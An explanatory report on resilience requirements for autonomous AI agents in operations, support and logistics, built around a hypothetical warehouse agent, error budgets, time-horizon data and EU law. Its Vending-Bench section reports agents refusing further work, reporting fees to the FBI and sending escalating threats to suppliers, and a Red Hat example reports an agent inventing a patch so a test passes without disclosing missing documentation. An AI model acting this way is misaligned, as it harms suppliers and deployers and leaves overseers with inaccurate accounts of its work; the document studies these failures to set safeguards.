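# Resilience requirements for autonomous AI agents in operations, support and logistics

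## Agents that run operations without supervision

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools, such as email, databases and ordering systems, over many steps. Companies use agents in IT operations, customer support and logistics, and some let them work unattended, with no person approving their actions before they take effect. Resilience requirements specify how soon an agent must notice when something goes wrong, how much damage is acceptable, and how soon normal work must resume. The deployer, which is the company that puts the agent to work, sets these requirements. They matter more as the work gets longer. When an agent reorders stock unattended for three weeks, no one rejects its bad orders, and its earlier mistakes affect the situation in which it makes later decisions.

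### How an agent works and what it remembers

The model only produces text, which the software around it, called the scaffold, turns into action. At each step the scaffold sends the model its instructions, a list of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model answers with a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, such as a request to look up product 4471 in the stock database. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends everything back for the next step. A run is one continuous stretch of this loop, from its start until it finishes or breaks down, and can contain thousands of steps.

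Apart from general knowledge from training, the model has only the text it is given. The context window limits the length of that text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Windows are now large, but long tasks still fill them. *Building an internal agent*, a practitioner's notes on agents for company workflows, describes a window of 1,047,576 tokens that can still run out, forcing the agent to shrink its history or give up. Well before that point, the model can become less able to recall information accurately as the window fills, a decline that *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Isabella He, 2026) describes as "context rot".

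Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls choosing what goes into the context window "context engineering". The lightest method is to delete raw tool results once the agent has used them. In compaction, the model summarises the run so far, and the scaffold opens a new window containing the summary. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, the summary in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool output. The agent there continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. An agent can also write notes to a file outside the window and read them later. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner, Artem Bredikhin, who says "every new context window is amnesia" and recommends written specifications, enforced tests, saving progress in small steps and a start-up script that gives each session a working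 state.

An agent in its second week may be working from summaries of summaries. If one of them leaves out a supplier's promise to replace a damaged delivery, the agent will carry on as if the supplier had never made the promise. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, lists loss of context as one of fifteen failure modes and points out that it produces no failure signal, because the missing text does not exist from the model's side.

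### What operations work has in common

A typical job in IT operations begins with an alert that a server's disk is nearly full. The agent reads the logs, finds the program that is writing too much, deletes old files, restarts the service and checks that the alert has cleared. In customer support, a customer writes that a parcel never arrived. The agent finds the order, checks the carrier's tracking, chooses a refund or a replacement under company policy, and replies. In logistics, a haulier cancels a truck, and the agent compares other carriers, books one, moves the unloading slot and tells the receiving site.

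None of these steps is especially hard on its own, but they depend on one another. The unloading slot depends on the booking, and the booking depends on having read the cancellation correctly. Feedback also comes late, so an order for the wrong quantity looks just like a correct one until somebody opens the truck on Thursday. Some actions cannot be undone, such as deleting a file that has no backup or sending an email that a supplier then reads.

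Two companies described in Lorica (2026), *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, restrict their agents' authority more than their reasoning. The ride-hailing company Lyft sends sensitive support issues involving fraud or safety to people, but does not prescribe every step its agents take. At the utility Duke Energy, agents coordinate engineering simulations for grid planning, while engineers review the results and make the decisions. Lorica also warns that most published results come from vendors or from the companies themselves.

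### The warehouse agent

In a hypothetical regional warehouse, an agent would handle 400 stock replenishment and delivery cases a day. About 300 would be decisions about whether to reorder a product and how much to order. The other 100 or so would be problems such as late trucks, short deliveries, damaged goods and missed unloading slots. At a dozen tool calls per case, the agent would make 4,800 calls a day and 33,600 in a seven-day week.

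The agent can read and update the stock database, read the demand forecast, place and cancel orders in the suppliers' ordering portals, book carriers, send email, and keep a notes file. It may spend up to $5,000 per order and $80,000 per day, and it usually spends about $60,000 a day. It can escalate a case, meaning hand it over, to any of three people: a shift supervisor on site from 06:00 to 22:00, a purchasing manager during office hours, and an IT technician on call overnight. Nobody who knows about stock is available between 22:00 and 06:00. The operator wants to move in stages towards having the agent work unattended for weeks at a time.

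### Reliability, robustness and resilience

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides definitions that still work well for autonomous agents. It defines reliability as "continuity of correct service" and robustness as dependability with respect to external faults, which originate outside the system. For example, a robust warehouse agent keeps handling cases properly while a supplier's portal is malfunctioning.

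A fault is the cause of an error, an error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure occurs when the service departs from what it should be. Many errors never cause a failure. A system can tolerate faults by detecting the error and recovering from it, either through rollback (returning to an earlier good state) or through rollforward (moving to a new state without the error). An agent can often roll back an order by cancelling it before it ships. It cannot take back an email, so it has to roll forward by sending a correction and continuing from there.

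Resilience has a less settled history. The 2004 paper mentions it only as a synonym for fault tolerance. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie later defined it more broadly as "persistence of dependability when facing changes", and classified the changes by how long they take (seconds to years) and whether anyone foresaw them. He also noted that fields such as ecology and child psychology use the word for adapting to change and recovering from setbacks. Deployers most need the sense of recovering from setbacks. For an agent in operations, resilience is the ability to notice a disturbance, limit the damage and return to normal work. A disturbance is any departure from normal conditions, such as a tool error, a late delivery, a demand spike or the agent's own mistake. Robustness focuses on external faults, so it leaves out the agent's own mistakes.

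An agent can score very well on accuracy and still be bad at running operations without supervision. Suppose that on Monday morning a warehouse agent orders four pallets of bottled water for $1,800. The supplier's portal accepts the order, but the reply is lost and the request times out. The agent submits the order again, and the same thing happens. The third attempt brings a confirmation, and the agent records one order for four pallets. On Thursday twelve pallets arrive, and the shift supervisor discovers the problem only when the warehouse runs out of floor space.

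A reviewer who marks Monday's cases from the agent's own log will find a confirmed order for the right product in the right quantity, and may give the agent 400 out of 400. A stricter reviewer who counts the water as wrong would give it 399, or 99.75%. Neither score reflects the fact that recovery took three days and a person had to start it. The $5,000 limit did not help because each order was well below it. Another agent might get ten ordinary cases wrong, for 97.5%, but check the portal's list of open orders after every timeout and cancel duplicates within minutes. That agent clearly handles this disturbance better, though which agent is better overall depends on how serious its ten mistakes are.

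Avižienis and colleagues would call the lost reply the fault and the mismatch between the agent's records and the supplier's the error. The failure came when the truck arrived on Thursday. The mistake stayed hidden for three days, during which it could have been fixed cheaply. Red Hat gives a similar case from programming. An agent that has to repair a failing test asks for the documentation and gets a "not found" response. It then invents a plausible patch without retrying or reporting the problem. The test passes, so a check of the output alone counts this as a success. Only the record of the agent's steps shows that it never read the documentation.

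Long runs can break down in several ways, including spiralling, overreaction and stalling. An agent spirals when an early error leads to others and it moves further from its task. It overreacts when its response is out of proportion to the disturbance. It stalls when it stops making progress, whether by waiting, repeating harmless actions, handing everything to people or wrongly declaring the work done.

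The water order could lead to any of these breakdowns. The agent might take the twelve pallets as evidence of a surge in demand and order more cups and coolers to match. It might cancel every open order with that supplier, or send every water, juice and soft drink case to the purchasing manager for the rest of the week. These breakdowns can go unnoticed. Vinay describes fabricated facts that pass into later steps without any error signal, and models that repeat work until a timeout exposes them.

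### How far companies let agents act alone

Surveys disagree on how many companies run agents. *85% of Enterprises Are Testing AI Agents. Only 5% Are Running Them* (Ellison, 2026) takes both figures from data by the network equipment maker Cisco. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports a survey by the communications vendor Sinch, in which 62% of enterprises had agents in production and 74% had rolled one back. The 5% and 62% figures are too far apart to measure the same thing, and probably neither is much use to someone deciding whether to run agents in one warehouse.

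In a July 2025 Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey of 603 business and technology leaders, 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes autonomously, and 43% trusted them only with limited or routine operational tasks (Fortune, 2025). The automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services sponsored the survey. Dynatrace's *The pulse of Agentic AI in 2026* found that 72% of respondents use agents for IT operations and related software work, with customer-facing applications growing fastest. It also reports that people verify 69% of agent decisions and that 13% of respondents rely exclusively on fully autonomous agents. Dynatrace sells monitoring software, so it has some interest in the finding that agents need monitoring.

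The trade publication VentureBeat asked a narrower question three times in 2026. In its June survey, reported in *The agent evaluation gap*, it asked whether an organisation would let an autonomous agent deploy a code or system change to production (the live systems that staff and customers use) based on automated evaluation results, without human validation. The 157 respondents worked at organisations with at least 100 employees, and 38% had the final say on AI purchases. Technology and software was the largest industry, at 23% of respondents, followed by retail, healthcare and manufacturing.

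Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, the share that already allowed agents to make some production changes or were building towards this within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The June report's figure of 66% is not directly comparable because it covers all respondents, including those whose organisations have no agents. The comparable figure for August is 47%, obtained by adding up Plumb's figures for all respondents.

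| 2026 survey | Respondents | Allow or plan it, all respondents | Allow or plan it, agent deployers only | Expect to keep human approval, agent deployers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 157 | 66% | – | – |
| July | 108 | – | 75% | 20% |
| August | 140 | 47% | 56% | 42% |

The July respondent count comes from *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Renascence.

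Some of the drop may reflect a change in who answered the survey. Use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and companies rarely change tools that fast, which suggests that rather different companies answered in August. Final purchasing decision-makers also made up more of the August sample than of July's (53% against 44%), but this can't fully explain the drop, because the share fell within that group too, from 88% to 61%. Plumb says both samples were self-selected readers and panel members.

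Current practice looks steadier than plans. Between June and August, the share of all respondents who already allowed low-risk agents to make changes without review fell from 34% to 27%, while the share still building towards it fell from 33% to 20%. Among respondents who had deployed agents, 32% already allowed it in August.

None of these respondents' answers concerned purchase orders or refunds. A software team can often restore the previous version of a program in minutes, but the warehouse cannot undo a delivery of eight surplus pallets of water that quickly. The answers about testing are more relevant to operations agents. Of the August respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% had seen an agent or other language model feature pass the internal tests and then cause a customer-facing failure within the past year. In June, 51% of organisations monitored only whether a live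 agent was functioning, and 23% monitored whether its answers were right. Uptime monitoring would not have detected a problem on the Monday of the triple water order.

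## Deciding how reliable the agent must be

A small chance of error at each step becomes a large one over a long run. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a run succeeds only if every step is right, a 100-step run succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100), and half of all such runs have failed by step 69. In most work, though, the agent can notice an error and fix it before it does harm. If it repairs 90% of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and a 100-step run succeeds about 90% of the time (0.999^100).

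The warehouse agent makes a dozen tool calls per case. With errors in 1% of calls and no repair, about 45 of its 400 daily cases would go wrong. Repairing 90% of the errors would reduce that to about five. Making the model ten times more accurate would have the same effect, but deployers usually can't do that. They can add a rule to check the supplier's open orders after every timeout.

The 90% is an average, though, and the repair rate can differ widely between types of error. An agent might correct nearly every mistyped product code, because the database rejects it, but never correct a duplicate order, because no check catches it. A deployer should therefore ask for the repair rate for each type of error.

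Over three weeks the agent makes 100,800 calls. At one lasting error per thousand calls, it would leave about 100 errors, and the chance of a flawless run is practically zero. "The run must succeed" is therefore a useless requirement for operations work. The deployer has to state how many errors are acceptable, how much each may cost and how long each may last.

### Half-lives and time horizons

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to relate reliability to the length of a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord assumed a constant hazard, meaning that the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of the task, as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in every minute. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

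S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life, the task length that the agent completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need, and the agent itself may be much faster. To find the longest task that an agent completes with probability p, solve for t, which gives t = h × log₂(1/p). For p = 0.99 the logarithm is 0.0145, so with a half-life of 16 hours the answer is about 14 minutes.

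| Required success rate | Task length, half-life 16 hours | Task length, half-life 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 12.9 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 6.1 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

The usual source for h is METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs an agent on each task six times, and fits a curve of the agent's success against the time people take (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

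Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as of October 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks.

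In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

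The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long people need to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could still shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The bottom rows of the table are therefore extrapolations from the half-life model.

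### Does the hazard stay constant?

Anyone approving a long run has reason to care whether the hazard rises or falls during it. A short trial understates the risk of a long run if the hazard rises, and overstates it if the hazard falls, because an agent that survives its first day is then safer on its tenth.

Ord found that a constant hazard explained METR's first data well, but those data already departed from it in one respect. A constant hazard implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, whereas *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, found it to be between a sixth and a quarter. This difference has a large effect at high reliability. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the type of curve METR fits would put the 99% horizon between 2.5 and 10 minutes at those ratios, rather than the 14 minutes implied by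 a constant hazard.

Later analyses of the same kind of data suggested that the hazard falls as a task goes on, and in 2026 Ord accepted this and dropped the constant hazard. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that this inference does not hold, because the combined curve looks just like a falling hazard if each task has its own constant hazard and some tasks are harder than others. The tasks do seem to differ in this way. METR reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

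Zhao also tested whether a longer task makes the same steps harder. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of simple sums in which each sum used the previous answer. It attempted 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths. The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when they were the whole chain, but in only 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a 48-step chain. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model showed a larger drop. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct answer to step 24 and asked for the second half as a new task, its error rate fell back to the level of a short task.

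These are small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a large model ordering stock. Zhao's reanalysis of METR's data found no evidence of a falling hazard either, and some signs of a rising one in the most capable models. But this reanalysis assumes that the early steps of long tasks are no harder than those of short ones, which was not true in the arithmetic experiment.

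On this evidence, a deployer should not count on an agent becoming safer as a run continues. The arithmetic result also suggests that an easy precaution is to have the agent start each case from the stock levels and open orders in the database instead of from its own account of the past week.

### What the published figures imply for one warehouse

If a typical warehouse case would take a person five minutes, the formula with a half-life of 16 hours gives a failure rate of 0.36%, or between one and two cases a day. The actual rate could be higher, because the 16-hour figure comes from well-specified software tasks.

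Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from OpenAI and Google on how agents perform on real work inside those companies. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google, according to Faisal. Naam puts METR-based estimates for matching models at 33 and 41 times those lengths, respectively. An 80% horizon of 16 minutes corresponds to a half-life of about 50 minutes, and the warehouse agent would then fail in about 27 cases a day, compared with 47 using Google's figure.

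Neither company's agents were ordering bottled water, and research tasks are probably harder to specify than reorders. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a formula that treats five-minute tasks as much safer than 25-minute ones may be wrong in that range. A forecast of one to 47 failures a day is too wide to justify approval. The deployer has to decide how many failures are acceptable and then measure how often the agent fails on the deployer's own cases.

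### Error budgets and impact tolerances

Engineers who run large websites set such a number using a method that Google's engineers described in the book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). They choose a measurement that users care about, such as the share of requests answered correctly, and set a target for it over a period. This target is called the service-level objective, and the gap between it and perfection is the error budget. A service with a target of 99.9% availability over 30 days may be down for 43 minutes. If the budget runs out, the team stops releasing new features until the service is reliable again.

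An error budget for an agent is the amount of failure allowed in a period before people reduce its autonomy by taking back some of the decisions. Setting this limit in advance avoids an argument after a failure between a manager who wants to switch the agent off and one who has promised savings.

Budgets count failures, so a $60 mistake uses up as much of the budget as a $20,000 one. UK financial regulators focus instead on how much disruption failures cause. Under rules in force since March 2022, banks, insurers and other firms must identify their important business services, such as making payments, and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the maximum tolerable disruption. Firms must express the tolerance as a length of time and may add other measures, such as the number of customers affected. They must assume that disruption will happen and test whether they could stay within the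 tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. They had until March 2025 to become able to stay within it.

A warehouse could set a tolerance in the same way. If the shelves hold two days of stock for most products, ordering can stop for 24 hours without much harm. That limit applies whether the cause is a supplier outage, an agent error or a manager pausing orders as a precaution.

### Targets from aviation and industrial safety

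Aviation has far stricter limits. Under US and European certification guidance for large aircraft, a failure condition that would cause a crash should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. For less severe conditions, the limit rises to one in ten million and then one in 100,000. The strictest of the four safety integrity levels in the industrial standard IEC 61508 allows a dangerous failure rate of one in a billion to one in 100 million per hour for safety functions that work continuously. One harmful error a day, which might be acceptable in a warehouse, is about 40 million times the aviation limit for failures that would cause a crash.

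The difference in stakes accounts for some of that, but the methods behind the numbers also do not carry over to AI agents. Engineers calculate the numbers from the measured failure rates of components and rely on backups that fail independently. A second copy of the same language model is a poor backup, since it will probably misread an ambiguous supplier email in the same way as the first. Aviation authorities do not assign failure probabilities to ordinary software. They require a development process whose strictness depends on the severity of a failure, with every piece of code traceable to a requirement, and nobody can trace a language model's behaviour in that way. Testing cannot fill the gap, because a billion hours of testing would take about 114,000 years.

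Two practices from these industries are still useful. The first is setting targets by severity, with much lower limits for the worst outcomes than for common ones. The second is putting a simple protective device outside the complicated system. For example, a program that blocks any order above $5,000 has only a few lines of logic, and engineers can test it by conventional methods that don't work for the agent.

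### A requirement sheet for the warehouse agent

The error rate of people doing the same task is a natural starting point, but general figures are not much help in estimating it. HEART, a 1980s method for estimating human error in industrial plants, gives a nominal error rate of 2% for a routine, rapid task and 0.04% for a very familiar one in good conditions. Replenishment could fit either description, so the operator needs its own records of how often staff make errors.

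Suppose the warehouse's staff handled 36,000 cases in the last 90 days, and a check against deliveries, invoices and stock counts found 180 harmful errors (0.5%), meaning errors that cost more than $50 or left a shelf empty. Nine of the 180 were irreversible, such as a promise to a carrier that the warehouse had to honour. The worst cost $7,000. Staff typically noticed an error after a day and corrected it a day later, and they referred 6% of cases to a manager.

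An agent's errors cluster more than people's do. One that misreads a supplier's new pack size may repeat the mistake on every product from that supplier, while three employees rarely make the same mistake 80 times in a night. The operator therefore starts from these figures but halves the permitted rate of harmful errors and sets separate limits on the damage from any one cause.

The operator can absorb a loss of $5,000 from a single incident. Unwanted stock loses about a fifth of its value in return freight, restocking fees and spoilage, so the agent must not place more than $25,000 of wrong orders before someone or something stops it. The present limits would let it place $100,000 of wrong orders overnight, for a loss of about $20,000. By 22:00 it has usually spent about $60,000 of its $80,000 daily limit. It could spend the other $20,000 before the limit resets at midnight, and another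 $80,000 before the supervisor arrives at 06:00. The operator needs a limit of $25,000 on new orders for the whole night, and the same limit for any two hours of the day.

The times allowed for noticing and fixing an error follow from the suppliers' terms. Most suppliers cancel an order free of charge within four hours, so if fixing the error takes two hours, two are left to notice it.

| Requirement | Staff baseline | Target for the agent | Evidence |
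|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-error rate | 0.5% of cases, or 60 in 30 days | At most 0.25%, or 30 in 30 days | Deliveries, invoices and stock counts |
| Irreversible-error rate | 3 in 30 days | At most 1 in 30 days | Sent emails, orders past the cancellation time |
| Maximum loss per incident | $7,000 | $5,000, counting all errors with one cause | Accounts |
| Time to notice | 1 day | 2 hours | First alert, compared with the time of the error |
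| Recovery time | 2 days | 4 hours, or by 10:00 if the disturbance starts overnight | Time at which stock, orders and records agree again |
| Escalation rate | 6% of cases | At most 5%, or 20 a day | Case records |

Below the table, the operator adds several rules. The agent's own log does not count as evidence that a case went well. Ordering may not stop for more than 24 hours for any reason. The purchasing manager owns the sheet and can suspend the agent without asking anyone. As soon as the agent has made 30 harmful errors or two irreversible ones, staff must approve every order for the rest of the 30-day period.

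The escalation limit prevents an agent from meeting all the other targets by handing over every difficult case. At ten minutes each, 20 cases take more than three hours of staff time a day, which is about what these three people can spare. A rate close to zero should also make the operator suspicious, since experienced staff referred 6%.

A budget of 30 harmful errors in 30 days allows one in every 4,800 tool calls. If the agent makes an error in 1% of its calls, it makes 48 a day and has to repair 47 of them, or about 98%. The 90% repair rate in the opening example would leave nearly five harmful errors a day and use up the budget in about a week.

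Neither of the two agents in the water example would pass. The triple order was one error in 400 cases, which is exactly the permitted rate, but it was discovered far too late. If the other agent's ten mistakes were all harmful and it repeated them every day, it would use up its monthly error budget in three days.

Some of these targets are easier to set than to verify. An operator that allows one irreversible error in 12,000 cases needs months of cases to show that the agent meets the limit. The sheet also leaves out qualities that researchers at Princeton measure separately, such as whether the agent does the same thing when it gets the same case twice.

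### Will better models make the targets unnecessary?

Someone who follows AI progress might object that writing requirements for the current model is a waste of time. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model that comfortably meets every number on the sheet can't be far away.

The arithmetic partly supports this. In the half-life model, the 99% horizon is one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon, a gap of about six doublings. At the current pace, agents that complete half of week-long tasks now would complete 99% of them less than two years from now. For ordinary reorders, the harmful-error target may well become easy to meet.

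But progress is slower where answers can't be checked automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that none of the evaluations AI models designed for METR's researchers were useful to them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models, including the top two on its own capability index, real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Performance also varies a good deal between tasks within one company. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports OpenAI figures in which agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours unaided, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the software that runs a trained model. Warehouses have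 both work that can be checked automatically and work that can't. A database can confirm a product code at once, but it takes days to learn whether trusting a supplier's promise was wise.

Even if models improve as fast as the objection assumes, the maximum loss per incident will still depend mostly on spending limits, and the recovery time on which staff are available overnight and how long a supplier allows for cancellation. A better model changes these less than it changes the error rate. Companies also tend to give better agents bigger jobs. An agent with half the error rate and four times the spending authority can do more damage than the one it replaced. Operators can only know that a new model has made a target easy to meet if they have written the target down and measured the agent against it.

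### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal resilience requirement. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to trust its output automatically, override it and stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, but gives no numbers. The system must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", and the article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this.

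Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and most agents in operations, support and logistics are not high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists the main high-risk uses, and ordering stock, rebooking trucks and answering questions about parcels are not among them. There are exceptions in all three fields:

- An IT agent may be high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure.
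- A support agent becomes high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for public benefits.
- A logistics agent becomes high-risk if it assigns tasks to workers on the basis of their behaviour or personal traits, or monitors and evaluates their performance.

The last of these is easy to drift into. If the warehouse operator later lets its agent assign shifts to pickers according to their past speed, the agent becomes a high-risk system.

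The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026), changed the application dates. The high-risk obligations for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI that serves as a safety component in products under EU safety legislation, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. Older compliance guides list the original Annex III date of 2 August 2026, which is no longer correct.

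Articles 14 and 15 apply mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it into service under its own name. A warehouse operator that builds its own agent can be both provider and deployer. Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. Whatever the risk level, people dealing with a support agent must be able to tell that it is an AI system, unless this is obvious.

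Ordinary liability law already applies to every agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said the passenger could claim the discount within 90 days of buying the ticket, but the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, among other things, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this argument. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

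The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Still, a company whose agent deals with customers should expect similar rulings elsewhere. An agent's orders can also bind the company. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all US states have adopted, software can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what it did. The operator that received twelve pallets of water would have a hard time refusing to pay because its agent should have ordered four. This is a good reason for the sheet to treat outgoing promises as irreversible.

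### Voluntary standards

NIST, the US standards agency, cannot impose requirements on private warehouses, and its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. In early 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an initiative on standards for AI agents, with an emphasis on security, protocols that let agents work together, and ways for an agent to prove its identity and its authority to act. Proof of identity and authority matters to an operator whose agent logs in to a dozen suppliers' portals.

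Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is probably the most directly useful of these documents for a deployer. It recommends that organisations assess and limit risks before deployment, for instance by restricting which tools and data an agent can reach. It also recommends that they name the people who remain accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and give users the information they need to use agents responsibly. The framework is voluntary, but Singaporean laws still apply to what an organisation's agents do.

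AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for them. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society, and companies can get a certificate after an independent audit and technical tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company earns money when agents need certificates and insurance, so it isn't neutral about how much they need them. A certificate may be evidence that a vendor has tested for known problems, but it can't show that the agent will stay below 30 harmful errors a month with this warehouse's suppliers.

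None of these three documents is binding by itself. A customer, an insurer or a parent company can make any of them binding by writing it into a contract, so a deployer should check its existing contracts for such clauses before approving an agent.

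## Spiralling after a mistaken belief

Spiralling makes the warehouse's $5,000-per-incident limit harder to stay within, because all the errors that follow from the first one count as the same incident. It typically starts with a mistaken belief, which here means that the agent treats a false claim in its context window or notes as true.

### How a spiral develops

Suppose the warehouse agent orders six pallets of paper towels for $2,400, and the supplier's confirmation gives Tuesday as the delivery date. A spiral could then develop in five steps:

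1. The agent misreads the situation. At 01:00 on Tuesday it assumes that the pallets have arrived, because it is Tuesday, and finds none in the stock database.
2. It acts on the error. It concludes that the supplier has lost the pallets, emails to ask where they are, and orders six more from a second supplier.
3. It takes a poor result as confirmation. Nobody answers the email at night, and the agent treats the silence as evasion.
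4. It records the error, writing in its notes file that the first supplier failed to deliver.
5. It escalates. The first supplier's truck arrives on Tuesday afternoon, but because of the note, the agent takes the pallets for the second supplier's order, delivered early. When the first supplier sends an invoice, the agent disputes it, cancels its other orders with that supplier and threatens legal action.

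Each step follows fairly sensibly from the one before, so a manager who sees only the disputed invoice may find the agent's case convincing. At 01:00 the agent only has to check the stock again later. By the time the invoice arrives, the agent has to discover that its own note is wrong, and it cannot take back the threat after sending it.

### The vending machine experiment of 2025

The misread delivery date comes from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an experiment for Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business. Language model agents each ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. The agent emailed suppliers to buy goods, another model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a second agent stocked the machine when told to. The main agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save unlimited notes. A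 run lasted up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was net worth at the end, including unsold stock.

Each model ran the task five times, and the results varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once, for five hours. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with, and in at least one run it sold nothing. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, and its worst run ended with $369. Someone deploying an agent gets one run, so the worst result should matter to them at least as much as the average.

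Runs with both strong and weak models usually failed because the agent assumed that an order had arrived as soon as the expected date came, although the goods might come later that day. It told the second agent to stock the machine, got an error, and then tried to solve a problem that did not exist. It could have avoided this by waiting for the delivery email.

In its shortest run, Sonnet made this mistake and also misunderstood the rules, believing that ten days without sales meant it had failed. It searched for a support team that did not exist and announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee continued, it reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. It then refused to do any more work, with $476 still in its account.

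The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before a delivery came, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day with increasingly harsh demands and deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. It demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50.

A few runs recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash had declared its business a failure by message 245. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that a delivery email it had already read was dated after its attempt to restock. It then restocked the machine and started selling again. Nothing in its routine had prompted it to reread the email.

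Running out of memory does not seem to explain these spirals. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's context window filled up with the day its sales stopped, and found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.167 across nine models). On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its window was full, while Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped 86 days before. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window. Nine averages are not much data, but they give deployers no reason to expect that a bigger window will prevent spirals. They also don't show whether the content of the window matters, which a later experiment tested directly.

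### Errors that breed errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts.

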